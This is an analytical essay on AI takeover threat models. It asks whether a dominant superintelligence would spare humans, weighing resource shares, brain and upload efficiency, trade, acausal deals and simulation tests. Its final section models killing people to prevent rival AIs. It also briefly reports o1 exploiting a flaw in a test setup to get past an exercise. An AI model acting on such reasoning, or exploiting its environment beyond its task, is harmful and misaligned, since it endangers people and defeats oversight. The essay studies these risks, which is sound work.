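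An AI would have a reason to hurry because its factories would grow exponentially. If a factory doubles in size every year, using extra material now to double it once more brings every later stage forward by a year. The Earth's surface is therefore worth far more at the start, as material for building the first factories, than its share of the Solar System suggests. A few years later, the same surface would add almost nothing. An AI that spared people throughout that early period would mainly lose time.

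### The price of delay

Turchin also converts his estimate of the share of mass into a delay. He supposes an AI needs a billion seconds, or about 30 years, to turn the planets into spaceships. Going without 2×10⁻¹³ of the material would delay it by the same fraction of that time, or 0.2 milliseconds. Light travels 60 kilometers in that delay (he gives 150), so the radius of the AI's sphere of influence would always be 60 kilometers smaller.

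The same method gives a delay of about 27 days for leaving the Earth intact. That is an overestimate if growth is exponential, because a process that doubles every year makes up a missing 0.2 percent in a little over a day. Replying to a reader, Turchin guessed that avoiding the Earth altogether would slow an AI by about a year, give or take a factor of ten. This figure seems more relevant because it includes the slow start.

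Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in Six Hours*, describe a project that an AI might want to finish quickly. Machines take Mercury apart and use about half of it to build mirrors around the Sun. The mirrors built in each five-year cycle power the mining in the next, so the machines move most of the material in the last four years of the 31-year project. Six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to launch probes to every reachable galaxy. Epoch AI, in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), asks people who expect such projects within a few years of automated research to think harder about what building one takes.

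The plan uses none of the Earth's material, because half of Mercury is enough. If the AI already had factories on Mercury, sparing the Earth would not delay the launch, apart from any effort to keep the planet lit. The delay would be significant only if reaching Mercury quickly required using up the Earth first. Losing one full five-year cycle at the start would postpone everything by five years.

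The expansion of the universe determines what five years are worth. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) defines the affectable universe as the region that signals from here could ever reach. Its radius is now 16.5 billion light-years and shrinks by about one light-year per year. A sphere's volume shrinks proportionally three times as fast as its radius, so the region loses 3/(16.5×10⁹) of its volume each year, or about one part in 5 billion. The proportion is much the same for any top travel speed between 2 and 100 percent of the speed of light. These figures assume that the expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts.

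One part in 5 billion is still about three galaxies. The affectable universe has around 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, so at least 6,000 stars pass out of reach every second. Turchin's delay of 0.2 milliseconds would put between one and about 130 stars out of reach. He estimated over a thousand, using larger numbers for the universe. A year's delay would put at least 200 billion stars out of reach.

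So the share of resources set aside to put people in habitats falls from 2×10⁻¹³ of the planets to about 10⁻²¹ of the affectable universe, while the amount rises from 5×10¹⁴ kilograms to at least one star, which typically weighs about 10³⁰ kilograms. The affectable universe is so large that even a minute fraction of it is enormous by human standards.

Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) estimates that each second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses about 10²⁹ potential lives if people run as software, and about 10¹⁴ if they stay biological. On these numbers, a kind AI might seem to have a case for sacrificing everyone alive to save a second. Turchin similarly suggests that even a friendly AI might take people apart early on because doing so would allow more minds to exist in the end.

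But Bostrom concludes that avoiding disaster matters much more than speed, even to someone who simply wants as many happy lives as possible, because the resources will last for billions of years. He calculates that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's *The precipice* (2020) likewise argues that the share of resources lost is what matters, and that this share grows too slowly to justify a rush. In his later paper, Ord says that waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by one part in 5 billion.

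The same reasoning applies to an AI that doesn't care about lives, as long as it values the whole future linearly. If consuming the Earth saved it a year but added more than one chance in 5 billion of ruining its plans, it would do better to wait. For the habitats, the threshold is about one chance in 10²¹. Nobody could estimate a probability that small, so risks that are hard to see could easily outweigh the value of the material.

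Soares points out that after building one superintelligence, humanity might build another, which could compete with the first. An AI that feared this would have a reason to disarm or kill people, even if their bodies and planet were worthless to it as material.

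## Whether human brains are worth keeping, copying or replacing

Valuing people as raw material ignores the fact that their brains are already computers. A human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, roughly what a dim light bulb draws. Whether an efficient intelligence should keep, copy or replace a brain depends partly on how well the brain computes for its weight and energy use.

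### How much a brain computes

Researchers estimate a brain's computing power by asking how fast a computer would have to be to do the same job, since a brain has no clock speed. They usually count floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* collects published estimates ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second.

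Much of that range comes from disagreement about how much biological detail matters. Figures in Sandberg's blog post *Energetics of the brain and AI* illustrate this. A simple model of a neuron takes 13 operations per simulated millisecond, or 1.3×10¹⁵ per second for a brain with 100 billion neurons. A more detailed model, which follows the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, takes about 1,200 operations per millisecond, or 1.2×10¹⁷ per second for the brain. Each neuron also has about 8,000 synapses, the junctions where it receives signals from other neurons. If every synapse needs its own copy of the detailed model, the total is about 10²¹ operations per second. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10²⁵ operations per second for a simulation that included the chemistry inside the cells.

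The highest figures measure how hard a brain is to imitate, which can be very different from how much useful computing it does. A reader of the AI Impacts page points out that simulating a few thousand molecules takes a powerful computer, even though the molecules do less meaningful computation than a Z80, a 1970s microprocessor that a cheap modern chip can imitate perfectly.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked instead how much computing would be enough to perform the brain's tasks. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

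- Estimate what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. He found estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible.
- Take a part of the brain whose job machines can already roughly do, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scale up. He gave this less weight, because nobody is sure what the visual cortex is doing or how much the retina resembles the rest of the brain.
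- Divide the brain's power by the Landauer limit to get a ceiling.
- Use the amount of communication inside the brain as a guide. He did not vet these estimates. AI Impacts' version, which compares how fast brains and supercomputers pass messages through a network, gives about 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷.

Carlsmith concludes that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10 percent. He does not claim that the brain itself performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, and his estimates leave out memory and data transfer, which a real machine would also need.

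At the B200's peak rate for 16-bit numbers, 10¹⁵ operations per second would take about 440 watts, or 22 times what the brain uses. Carlsmith's plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ would take between 4 watts and 44 kilowatts. So a leading chip of 2025 might already use less energy than the brain, or it might use about 2,000 times as much.

The chip's disadvantage is probably larger than its peak rate suggests, because moving data takes a lot of energy. Adding two 32-bit numbers can take about 20 femtojoules (2×10⁻¹⁴ joules), according to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, while fetching them from memory can take some 64,000 times as much. A synapse stores information where it computes, so the brain avoids most of this data movement.

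### How close the brain is to the limits

A twentyfold advantage over present chips would matter little if much better hardware were possible. By the Landauer limit, 20 watts at body temperature could erase at most 6.7×10²¹ bits per second. (Sandberg's post gives 1.6×10²², because it uses too low a value for the limit.) How close the brain comes to the limit depends on what counts as an erasure. If each synapse performs as many operations as the detailed model assumes, and each operation erases one bit, the brain is within a factor of seven of the limit. But Sandberg also cites a simple model in which a neuron loses about one bit of information each time it fires. If each neuron fired once per second, the whole brain would lose 10¹¹ bits per second and use nearly 70 billion times the minimum energy.

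In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size. His argument depends on three energy requirements that he adds to the Landauer limit.

The first is reliability. A bit represented by only the Landauer energy, about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature, is so easily disturbed that it is wrong half the time. (An electronvolt is 1.6×10⁻¹⁹ joules.) Cannell estimates that about 0.1 electronvolts reduces the error rate to 1 percent, and that a dependable bit takes about 1 electronvolt, or 50 times the Landauer energy.

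Wiring adds to this. He treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometer long, and counts one bit's energy for every tile that a signal crosses. By his figures, the brain has about a million kilometers of wiring carrying about 10 bits per second, which uses about 1 watt. He also treats each synapse as an analog multiplier that needs many charged particles to represent a number precisely, and estimates that this adds 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain. The total is not far below what the brain uses.

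*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, disputes all three energy requirements. Representing a bit reliably takes more energy than the Landauer minimum, but a machine can recover most of it when it erases the bit, and only the Landauer minimum has to become heat. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Nothing in physics requires multiplication to be analog. The reply puts Cannell's figure for an 8-bit multiplication at about 6,000 electronvolts, whereas the minimum for a digital version is less than 0.32.

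Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which, like brains, turn all the energy of each bit into heat. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation", and that reversible machines might eventually do better. The two sides disagree less about the Landauer limit than about whether anyone will build hardware that recovers its signal energy. The reply's other complaint, that a claim about what engineers can build should not be presented as a consequence of thermodynamics, seems fair.

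The wire model has problems even for conventional hardware. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports on a contest, partly funded by Cannell, for the best technical criticism of his post. One winner, Steven Byrnes, considered a wire a tenth of a millimeter long whose voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. The signal crosses the wire so quickly that the voltage rises everywhere at almost the same time. Neighboring tiles never hold different bits, so there is no tile-to-tile copying that would have to release heat.

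Another entry calculated the energy use of a real coaxial cable, 100 meters long, carrying a one-watt signal at 5 gigahertz. About nine-tenths of the watt turns into heat, but the cable could in theory carry 160 billion bits per second. It would therefore lose about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, compared with Cannell's supposed minimum of 10. The example shows that the tile model is not a law of physics. But nobody could wire a brain with rigid cable, and a brain-sized machine with thin wires might still have energy losses like the ones Cannell describes. The organizer of the contest, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more skeptical of it.

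Cannell's argument about size also depends on how the brain is cooled. He calculates that shrinking the brain tenfold at the same power would heat it to about 1,180 K. But he assumes that the heat radiates from the brain's own surface, and a commenter points out that coolant could carry it to a larger surface elsewhere.

Cannell may well be right about the hardware of the next few decades. But a dominant intelligence could wait longer and keep its computers much colder than a living brain. Being close to the limits for warm, conventional hardware would therefore protect brains only for a while.

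### Brain tissue as computing matter

The essay *Thoughts On Computronium*, from about 2020, treats the brain's efficiency as good news. If evolution has already produced something close to the best possible computer, a friendly superintelligence might fill the universe with brain tissue, perhaps even with happy people, and would have no need to turn anyone's atoms into something else.

The essay compares a brain with Fugaku, then the fastest supercomputer. It estimates that the brain performs 20 petaflops (2×10¹⁶ operations per second) on 20 watts, or a million billion operations per joule, compared with 15 billion for Fugaku. The ratio is about 67,000, which is nearly five orders of magnitude, though the essay calls it six. The brain figure comes from Ray Kurzweil, who multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 firings per second. According to Sandberg, even an average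 of 3.1 firings per second would take more energy than the brain has. At that rate, Kurzweil's method gives about 3×10¹⁴ operations per second, which makes the brain only about seven times as efficient as a B200 working with 16-bit numbers.

The essay then estimates when computers will match the brain's energy efficiency. The most efficient supercomputer performed 5 billion operations per joule in 2014, 17 billion in 2017 and 26 billion in 2020. The essay treats this as a steady gain of 3 billion a year and arrives at a date around the year 300,000.

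But growth from 5 billion to 26 billion in six years is also a doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, reaching a million billion would take about 15 more doublings, or 38 years. Six years of data cannot show which curve is right, but hardware usually improves in proportion to what it can already do. Linear growth, the basis for the 300,000-year forecast, would have given about 41 billion after five more years, in 2025, but that year's leader, KAIROS, reached 73 billion. That is still slower than the earlier doubling rate, so 38 years may be too optimistic.

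The essay's figures for computing per kilogram contain similar slips. Its figure for the K computer of 2011 is a hundred times lower than its own numbers imply. It also describes growth since 2018 as slower than before, although the yearly gain it reports for that period is about five times larger than the earlier one.

These mistakes don't refute the idea behind the essay, since brain tissue might still be the best hardware available for some purposes. But it would be good only for the kind of work brains do. Sandberg gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer a tiny fraction of a second. Neurons could presumably be wired to sort quickly, but nobody knows how to program living tissue for arbitrary jobs.

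Brains grown in vats would also take too long to train, according to a reply in the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. A trained program can be copied to a million chips within hours, whereas every new brain has to learn from the beginning.

Even if brain tissue were the best available computer, people could take little comfort from that. Neurons could be kept in a vat without a body, and their owner would have no efficiency reason to give them a happy life. The essay moves from brain matter to "human beings enjoying lives worth living" as though the first guaranteed the second.

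### People as power sources and processors

People would be a poor source of energy for machines, although machines farm them for it in the film *The Matrix*. An adult who eats about 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in roughly 100 watts, and nearly all of it leaves as heat at about 37 °C. In a room at 20 °C, even a perfect engine could turn only 5.5 percent of that heat into work. All human bodies together give off about 1 trillion watts, so the machines could get at most 55 billion watts, about 0.3 percent of what people now use. Feeding everyone takes about 100 trillion watts of sunlight, which solar panels at 25 percent efficiency would turn into 25 trillion watts, about 450 times as much as the machines could get from body heat.

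Making people pedal would be better, but still inefficient. A person pedaling at 75 watts for eight hours delivers about 2.2 megajoules of work. Muscles are around 25 percent efficient, so the pedaling takes 8.6 megajoules of food, and staying alive for the day takes about as much again. An engine that burned all that food at 35 percent efficiency would deliver nearly three times the work and could run day and night.

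Renting people's brains is a more serious proposal, since brains are good at thinking. But the brain's 20 watts are only a fifth of what the body uses, and people spend most of their lives not working. Suppose a person uses an average of 100 watts of food energy from birth to 65, and works 2,000 hours a year from the age of 20. Each hour of work then takes about 0.63 kilowatt-hours of food energy, more than the 0.44 kilowatt-hours a chip would need to run for an hour at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

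Sunlight makes the comparison worse. With crops that store 1 percent of it, the worker needs 63 kilowatts of light for every hour on the job, while the chip needs less than 2. Even a brain in a vat, with no body and no days off, would need 2 kilowatts of light to supply its 20 watts of sugar. Its advantage per joule is lost in the field. (An intelligence that could make sugar efficiently from electricity would restore it.)

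Food is also a small part of what workers cost. In a comment on his own post, Cannell estimates that a simulated worker might run on a kilowatt, which by his figures is 100 times what a brain uses but only 10 times what a whole body uses. He also estimates that human workers cost ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as much as the energy they use. A dominant intelligence wouldn't have to pay wages, but it would have to house people, and guard them if they were unwilling.

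Getting work into and out of human brains is another problem. Sandberg mentions estimates that people consciously handle perhaps 40 bits per second. At that rate, a person would need more than six years to take in a gigabyte. The kind of implant Kurzweil expects might be faster, but it would have to deliver problems in a form neurons can use.

People would be most valuable as processors to an intelligence that arrived while chips were scarce. *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* (Grace 2016) calculated that all the world's computers at the time could run only about a hundred to a thousand brains' worth of AI, using the median estimate of 10¹⁸ operations per second for a brain. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ would make the number a thousand times larger, but still tiny beside the human population. On that lower estimate, matching 8 billion brains would take about 3.5 trillion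 watts of B200 chips running at their peak rate, a fifth of all the power people now use. Until an AI had built hardware on that scale, it might do better to employ people than to replace them, but afterwards it would need them only for whatever its hardware did worse.

### What an upload would weigh

Uploading would let an intelligence keep minds without bodies. Turchin guesses that an upload might weigh a thousandth as much as a body. That is about 70 grams per person, which would have to include the processor, its memory, and a share of the power supply and radiator.

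Present hardware is far heavier. A comment under *Thoughts On Computronium* puts Nvidia's RTX 3090, a graphics card from 2020, at 36 trillion operations per second and 2.2 kilograms. Reaching 10¹⁵ operations per second would take 28 of these cards, weighing 61 kilograms in total, nearly as much as the person. Memory may not be an obstacle in the long run. Cannell assumes a brain holds around 10¹⁵ bits, which would fit in a cube less than a tenth of a millimeter across at the density Drexler calculated for molecular memory.

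So the saving and the energy needed both depend on how good the hardware is and how much of the brain the upload has to reproduce. The table shows the power each uploaded person would need at the B200's peak 16-bit rate, and the share of the Sun's light that solar panels with 25 percent efficiency would have to collect to run 7.5 billion uploads.

| What the computer reproduces | Operations per second | Power per person | Share of the Sun's light |
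|---|---|---|---|
| The brain's performance (Carlsmith) | 10¹⁵ | 440 watts | 3×10⁻¹⁴ |
| A network of firing neurons | 10¹⁸ | 440 kilowatts | 3×10⁻¹¹ |
| The electrical behavior of cells | 10²² | 4.4 billion watts | 3×10⁻⁷ |
| The chemistry of cells | 10²⁵ | 4.4 trillion watts | 3×10⁻⁴ |

The last three rows use Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates. Keeping people alive in space habitats would take about 3×10⁻¹³ of the Sun's light, and sparing the Earth would take 4.5×10⁻¹⁰. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* ranks uploads as needing fewer resources than living bodies, and living bodies as needing fewer than the Earth. For light, this ranking holds with present chips only in the first row. An upload that had to reproduce the electrical behavior of every cell would use hundreds of times more light than leaving the planet alone. With chips a million times better, even this kind of upload would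 need only about as much light as a habitat.

The first row may be the wrong one to use for preserving a particular person. Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to match what brains can do, and a machine could do all of that without reproducing anyone's mind. Preserving a specific person may take more detail, and nobody knows how much.

Scanning everyone and never running the files would be even more efficient, because an archive needs hardly any energy. If efficiency were the only consideration, the intelligence might do only that.

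### Whether the person survives

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers splits the question of whether a person would survive uploading into whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. He thinks nobody knows why brains are conscious, but he finds no principled reason why a system made of neurons could be conscious and one made of silicon could not.

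Chalmers's main argument imagines replacing a brain bit by bit. Tiny machines learn to imitate one neuron exactly, take its place, and move on to the next. Since each replacement does what the neuron did, the person behaves as before and reports nothing unusual. If consciousness vanished suddenly along the way, replacing a single neuron, or even part of one, could end all conscious experience. If it faded gradually instead, there would be people whose experience had half faded but who sincerely insisted that everything looked the same. Chalmers finds both outcomes much less plausible than consciousness persisting throughout.

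He concludes that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. He thinks consciousness is like a computer, which is still a computer when simulated, and unlike a rainstorm, which isn't wet when simulated. Biological theorists disagree and hold that only living systems can be conscious. If they are right, uploading everyone would leave no one conscious.

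A conscious upload might still be somebody else. An identical twin with exactly the same thoughts would be a different person, and killing one twin would not be harmless because the other survived. Chalmers gives an argument on each side:

- Suppose a scanner copies Dave without harming him. The man who walks out of the laboratory is Dave, it seems, and the program is a copy. Destroying the original during the scan would hardly turn the copy into Dave, so destructive uploading kills him.
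- Suppose instead that surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. Replacing 1 percent does not kill anyone, so Dave is still there at the end. Doing the same thing over hours or seconds seems no different in principle, so he should also survive if it happens all at once.

The two arguments can't both be right. An optimist about survival can answer the first by saying that Dave splits in two, as a worm might, and survives as both. A pessimist can answer the second by saying that the intermediate stages matter, just as a ship whose planks are replaced one at a time remains the same ship, while a copy built from scratch is a different one.

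Chalmers also considers the view that there is no deep fact about whether a person survives. On this view, a person is connected to their future self by memory, cause and effect, and having the same body. Uploading keeps the first two and loses the third, so it would be nearly as good as waking up in the morning, though waking up would also amount to less than people imagine. Chalmers doesn't settle on a theory. He leans toward optimism about destructive uploading but would hesitate to undergo it, and he is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading.

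Gradual uploading, the form Chalmers trusts most, is also the least convenient for an efficient intelligence. It needs a living brain and machinery for every neuron in it, whereas a destructive scan needs only a preserved brain. His argument about consciousness also assumes that each replacement does exactly what the original part did, but the large energy savings come from leaving things out. Sandberg thinks the right simplifications could cut the computing a hundredfold, and an owner who cared only about the output could cut a good deal more. The more the owner simplified an upload, the less Chalmers's argument would apply to it, though the upload might still say that it felt fine.

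## Whether a dominant intelligence would pay to spare people

An intelligence that cared only about output would have no reason to preserve anyone, in a body or in a computer. But preserving people would take less than a billionth of the Sun's light, even if the whole Earth stayed lit. Even a very weak reason to spare people could therefore be enough, as long as the intelligence had no stronger reason to get rid of them.

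### Caring a little

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued along these lines in a comment under Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing humans would add between a trillionth and a billionth to an AI's resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Christiano expected an AI's preferences to be messy, like people's, and he saw many ways it might come to care slightly about the civilization that built it.

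Suppose an AI gives weight w to people's survival and 1 − w to a project whose success is proportional to its resources. If sparing people uses a share c of those resources, the AI should spare them when w > (1 − w)c, which is approximately w > c when c is very small. Christiano thought that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by about a month. If each year of delay loses one part in 5 billion of everything the AI could ever reach, a month loses about 1.7×10⁻¹¹, so a weight of one part in 50 billion would be enough for the AI to spare people.

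However, the more ambitious an AI is, the more it has to care about people to spare them. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imagines an AI that counts each human death as −1 and each star it can use as +1,000, and expects it to slow its expansion for people's sake. Killing 8 billion people would be as bad for this AI as losing 8 million stars. But at least 6,000 stars pass out of reach every second, so it would kill everybody rather than accept a delay of more than about 22 minutes.

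Soares's post was about an AI that was completely indifferent to people, and he did not want to argue there about one that cared slightly. He thought that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it good values.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares the Earth's sunlight to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Arnault can afford $77, but that gives him no reason to send it to anyone in particular. He would run out of money after about 2.2 billion such gifts, and there are many more possible things to spend $77 on. Yudkowsky adds that human bodies need only a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Whether an AI spared people would therefore depend on whether it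 wanted them alive, not on the size of the Solar System.

That is a good answer to people who think the size of the Solar System will protect us. One reader in the discussion under *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* accepts the essay's conditional claim that superintelligences would not spare the light if they did not care about us. But the argument doesn't answer Christiano, who expects an AI to have some interest in people specifically. When Notre-Dame burned in 2019, Arnault's family and company pledged 200 million euros to rebuild it because it already stood out to them among billions of possible causes. Humans might stand out in the same way to an AI that had learned from human writing and worked with human users.

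Being prominent can also put people at risk. Christiano allows that an AI might slightly prefer people dead, and that preference would matter as much as an equally slight one for sparing them. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans", but he expected it to build an optimized imitation. He compares this to people who set out to preserve the environment but also decide to end the suffering of wild animals, so that what they preserve is no longer the nature they started with.

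Efficiency makes this problem worse, because the AI would try to get whatever it valued in people using as few resources as possible. If it valued contented human voices, a program that only expressed contentment would use less energy than a person. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against assuming that an AI that acts nice 95 percent of the time is 95 percent nice. It could have many reasons for acting that way, and most of them would not lead it to give people a good future.

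An AI might also leave the sunlight alone because it was easygoing. Yudkowsky replies that companies would consider such an AI a failure and build a more persistent one. His example is o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. In one security exercise, the software that o1 had to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test setup and used it to start the software and make it print the answer. This shows persistence at an assigned task, but not that an AI would want the last billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky's more general point is that a lazy AI might build a tireless one to do its work, since that could take the least effort.

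In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that AIs which had seized power would be about 85 percent likely to have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. He thinks there is about a 20 percent chance that a small motivation would not be enough, so the chance that it exists and is sufficient is roughly 70 percent. It could fail if the AI was so impatient that even a month's delay mattered, or if several AIs were racing and none could slow down without falling behind. An AI might also never get around to such a minor priority, as often happens with people and organizations. And a small motivation might only be enough to keep people in a shelter while the oceans boiled.

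The reader with the 22-minute AI puts the chance that AIs would have even a little reason to care at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Nobody can measure what such an AI would prefer, so both figures are guesses.

### What trade protects

Some people expect an AI to spare humans because it could gain by trading with them. They appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two countries that eat hot dogs in buns.

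| Hours of labor | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| For 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, alone | 26 | 50 |
| For 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at making both hot dogs and buns. But in the time each country takes to make 10 hot dogs, Freedonia could make 22.5 buns, while Sylvania could make only 15. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns for each hot dog. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and exchanges them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries eat as much as before and work less.

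Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* uses comparative advantage to make a hopeful case about AI. People have limited time and AI has limited computing power, so it can make sense to leave some work to people even if AI would do it better. But comparative advantage compares trading with being left alone. *Comparative Advantage and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that it doesn't rule out one party doing better still by killing the other and taking its property.

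Let T be what the stronger party gains from trade, V the value of the weaker party's resources, and K the effort needed to take them. The stronger party does better by taking them if V − K > T. Freedonia saves one hour by trading. If Sylvania's land would save it five hours, and seizing and holding the land took two, conquest would save it three hours overall. Freedonia would still gain more from conquest if Sylvania became somewhat better at making hot dogs.

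The history of the Americas is a warning that trade may not protect the weaker party. One participant in the LessWrong discussion claims that Europeans didn't trade much with Native Americans, and another calls this wildly mistaken. The second is right, since the fur trade alone lasted for centuries. But Europeans took the land because it was often worth more to them than the trade.

Trade might fail to keep people alive even if nobody attacked them. For each hour of work, a person fed on ordinary crops may need more than 30 times as much sunlight as a chip that could match a brain. If chips were plentiful, an AI would have no reason to pay a person more than the cost of running a chip to do the same work, so an hour's wages would cover about 3 percent of what the worker needed. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* makes the general point that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a job for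 everyone who wants one, or keep wages above any particular level.

Wages could be much higher while chips were scarce, and the economist Noah Smith has argued that this scarcity could keep people employed. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* discusses an exception Smith mentions, in which people and AIs compete for a limited resource such as energy. A commenter on *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* draws the harsher conclusion that it would make more sense to get rid of the humans and use the resources that would have sustained them to produce more AI labor.

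In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare people to horses, most of which lost their jobs to cars. They write that the remaining horses are either still useful or have owners who love them. They expect people to stop being useful, so they think our survival depends on whether the AI cares about us.

Incentives give people some protection from those who do not care about them. Grace notes that even particularly evil humans mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable because it is not in their interest. She expects incentives to restrain a smaller range of values in more capable creatures. The range would be smaller still for a dominant intelligence, since nobody within reach could punish it.

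### Keeping people for study or for sale

People might be worth keeping as evidence. An AI that expected to meet other civilizations would want to know how intelligence evolves and how evolved creatures behave, and humans are the only example available. They could also prove useful in some way it had not yet thought of.

But the AI would not have to keep many people for this, or keep them alive for long. Scans of everyone's brains might fit into about two liters of Drexler's molecular memory. With that archive, the AI could run simulations or grow new people when it needed them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that even an AI with some taste for interesting things would find better uses for our matter.

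The possibility that people will be useful later also has limited value. If q is the chance that living people will become useful, and R is the amount of resources needed to recreate them at that point, the AI should use at most q × R to keep them alive until then. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, written as advice to a future AI against preserving humanity, criticizes people who make this argument for never working out whether recreating humans would take more resources than preserving them. R could be small with a good archive, but it might be large if scans lost something important.

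An AI that doesn't value people might still preserve them if someone else would pay for them. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store human brain states and sell them to aliens, who might give the people in them somewhere to live. This would require aliens who value people and an AI that believes it might meet them.

Some versions don't require the agents to meet. In acausal trade, two agents that can't communicate each predict what the other would do, and each does something the other wants because it expects the same in return. A related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, starts from the possibility that the universe contains many agents who reason alike. If so, an agent's decision to be generous to others' values is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are being generous to its own. Christiano thinks this could be enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything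 that matters a lot to evolved civilizations. Soares says the idea has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it closely.

Any buyers would also have other uses for their resources. Greenblatt thinks it plausible that almost nobody elsewhere would want to spend resources on rescuing this particular humanity, although a tiny fraction of them might be enough. The skeptical reader of his post objects that the aliens would have to regret the loss of humans so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere would not make up for it. That requirement seems too strict, since collectors pay for rare things without thinking them better than everything else. But a collector might be satisfied with very few people.

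### An intelligence that is unsure

A dominant intelligence might be unsure whether it was dominant. Christiano suggests that humans who survived elsewhere could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that treat people kindly. An AI in the real world could then wonder whether it was in such a test.

Suppose the AI would have to give up a billionth of what it could otherwise control to spare people, and the testers would give it a millionth of that amount for sparing them. If the chance that it is being tested is s, it should spare people when s × 10⁻⁶ > (1 − s) × 10⁻⁹, or when s is more than about one in a thousand, so sparing them could be worthwhile even if the AI were almost certain that its victory was real.

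The argument's weakness is its assumption that the testers would reward kindness. Some might instead reward ruthlessness, or something unrelated to people. If the AI thought kindness and ruthlessness equally likely to earn the same reward, the prospect of that reward would give it no reason to prefer kindness. The testers must also be able to offer something the AI values, and it might care only about the world outside the simulation. Even Greenblatt, who counts this among the possible reasons for sparing people, says it is unclear how it would work out.

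*Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI, assumes that the AI neither loves nor hates people. The letter relies on uncertainty, and its authors say they cannot predict the AI's goals, whether other powerful agents will exist, or what the AI will think about decision theory. They also apologize for any processing power the AI wastes on irrelevant arguments.

An AI could also be unsure about what it ought to want. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider people who are similarly unsure about ethics. Such a person might think it likely that the best use of all resources is to create new minds that can live extraordinarily good lives. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that this person should still reserve some resources for existing humans than that they should give the new minds everything.

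By the same reasoning, even an AI that is nearly certain people don't matter might spare them. Suppose it is 99 percent sure that only computation has value, but sees a 1 percent chance that killing everyone would destroy half the value of the future. It would expect to lose 0.5 percent of that value by killing them, which is millions of times more than a billionth. Since it could not undo the killing, it would also do well to wait until it knew more.

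This helps only if people matter on one of the views the AI takes seriously. An AI unsure whether to compute the digits of π or of √2 would have no reason to spare anyone. The computer scientist Stuart Russell therefore proposes building machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine needs people as a source of evidence. If its goal is to satisfy their preferences, it will still have a reason to spare them after it has learned what they want, but not if it needed them only as evidence.

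### People as a threat

These reasons for sparing people are all weak, and the fear that people will build a rival superintelligence could be a much stronger reason to kill them. Soares argues that taking people apart would be easier than monitoring them all closely enough to ensure they never build one.

Suppose that sparing people takes a share c of the AI's resources and leaves a chance d that they ruin its plans. The AI will spare them only if its concern for them exceeds c + d. If c is a billionth and d is a millionth, the threat matters a thousand times more than the resources, so an AI that cared just enough about people to give up the Earth's sunlight would still kill them.

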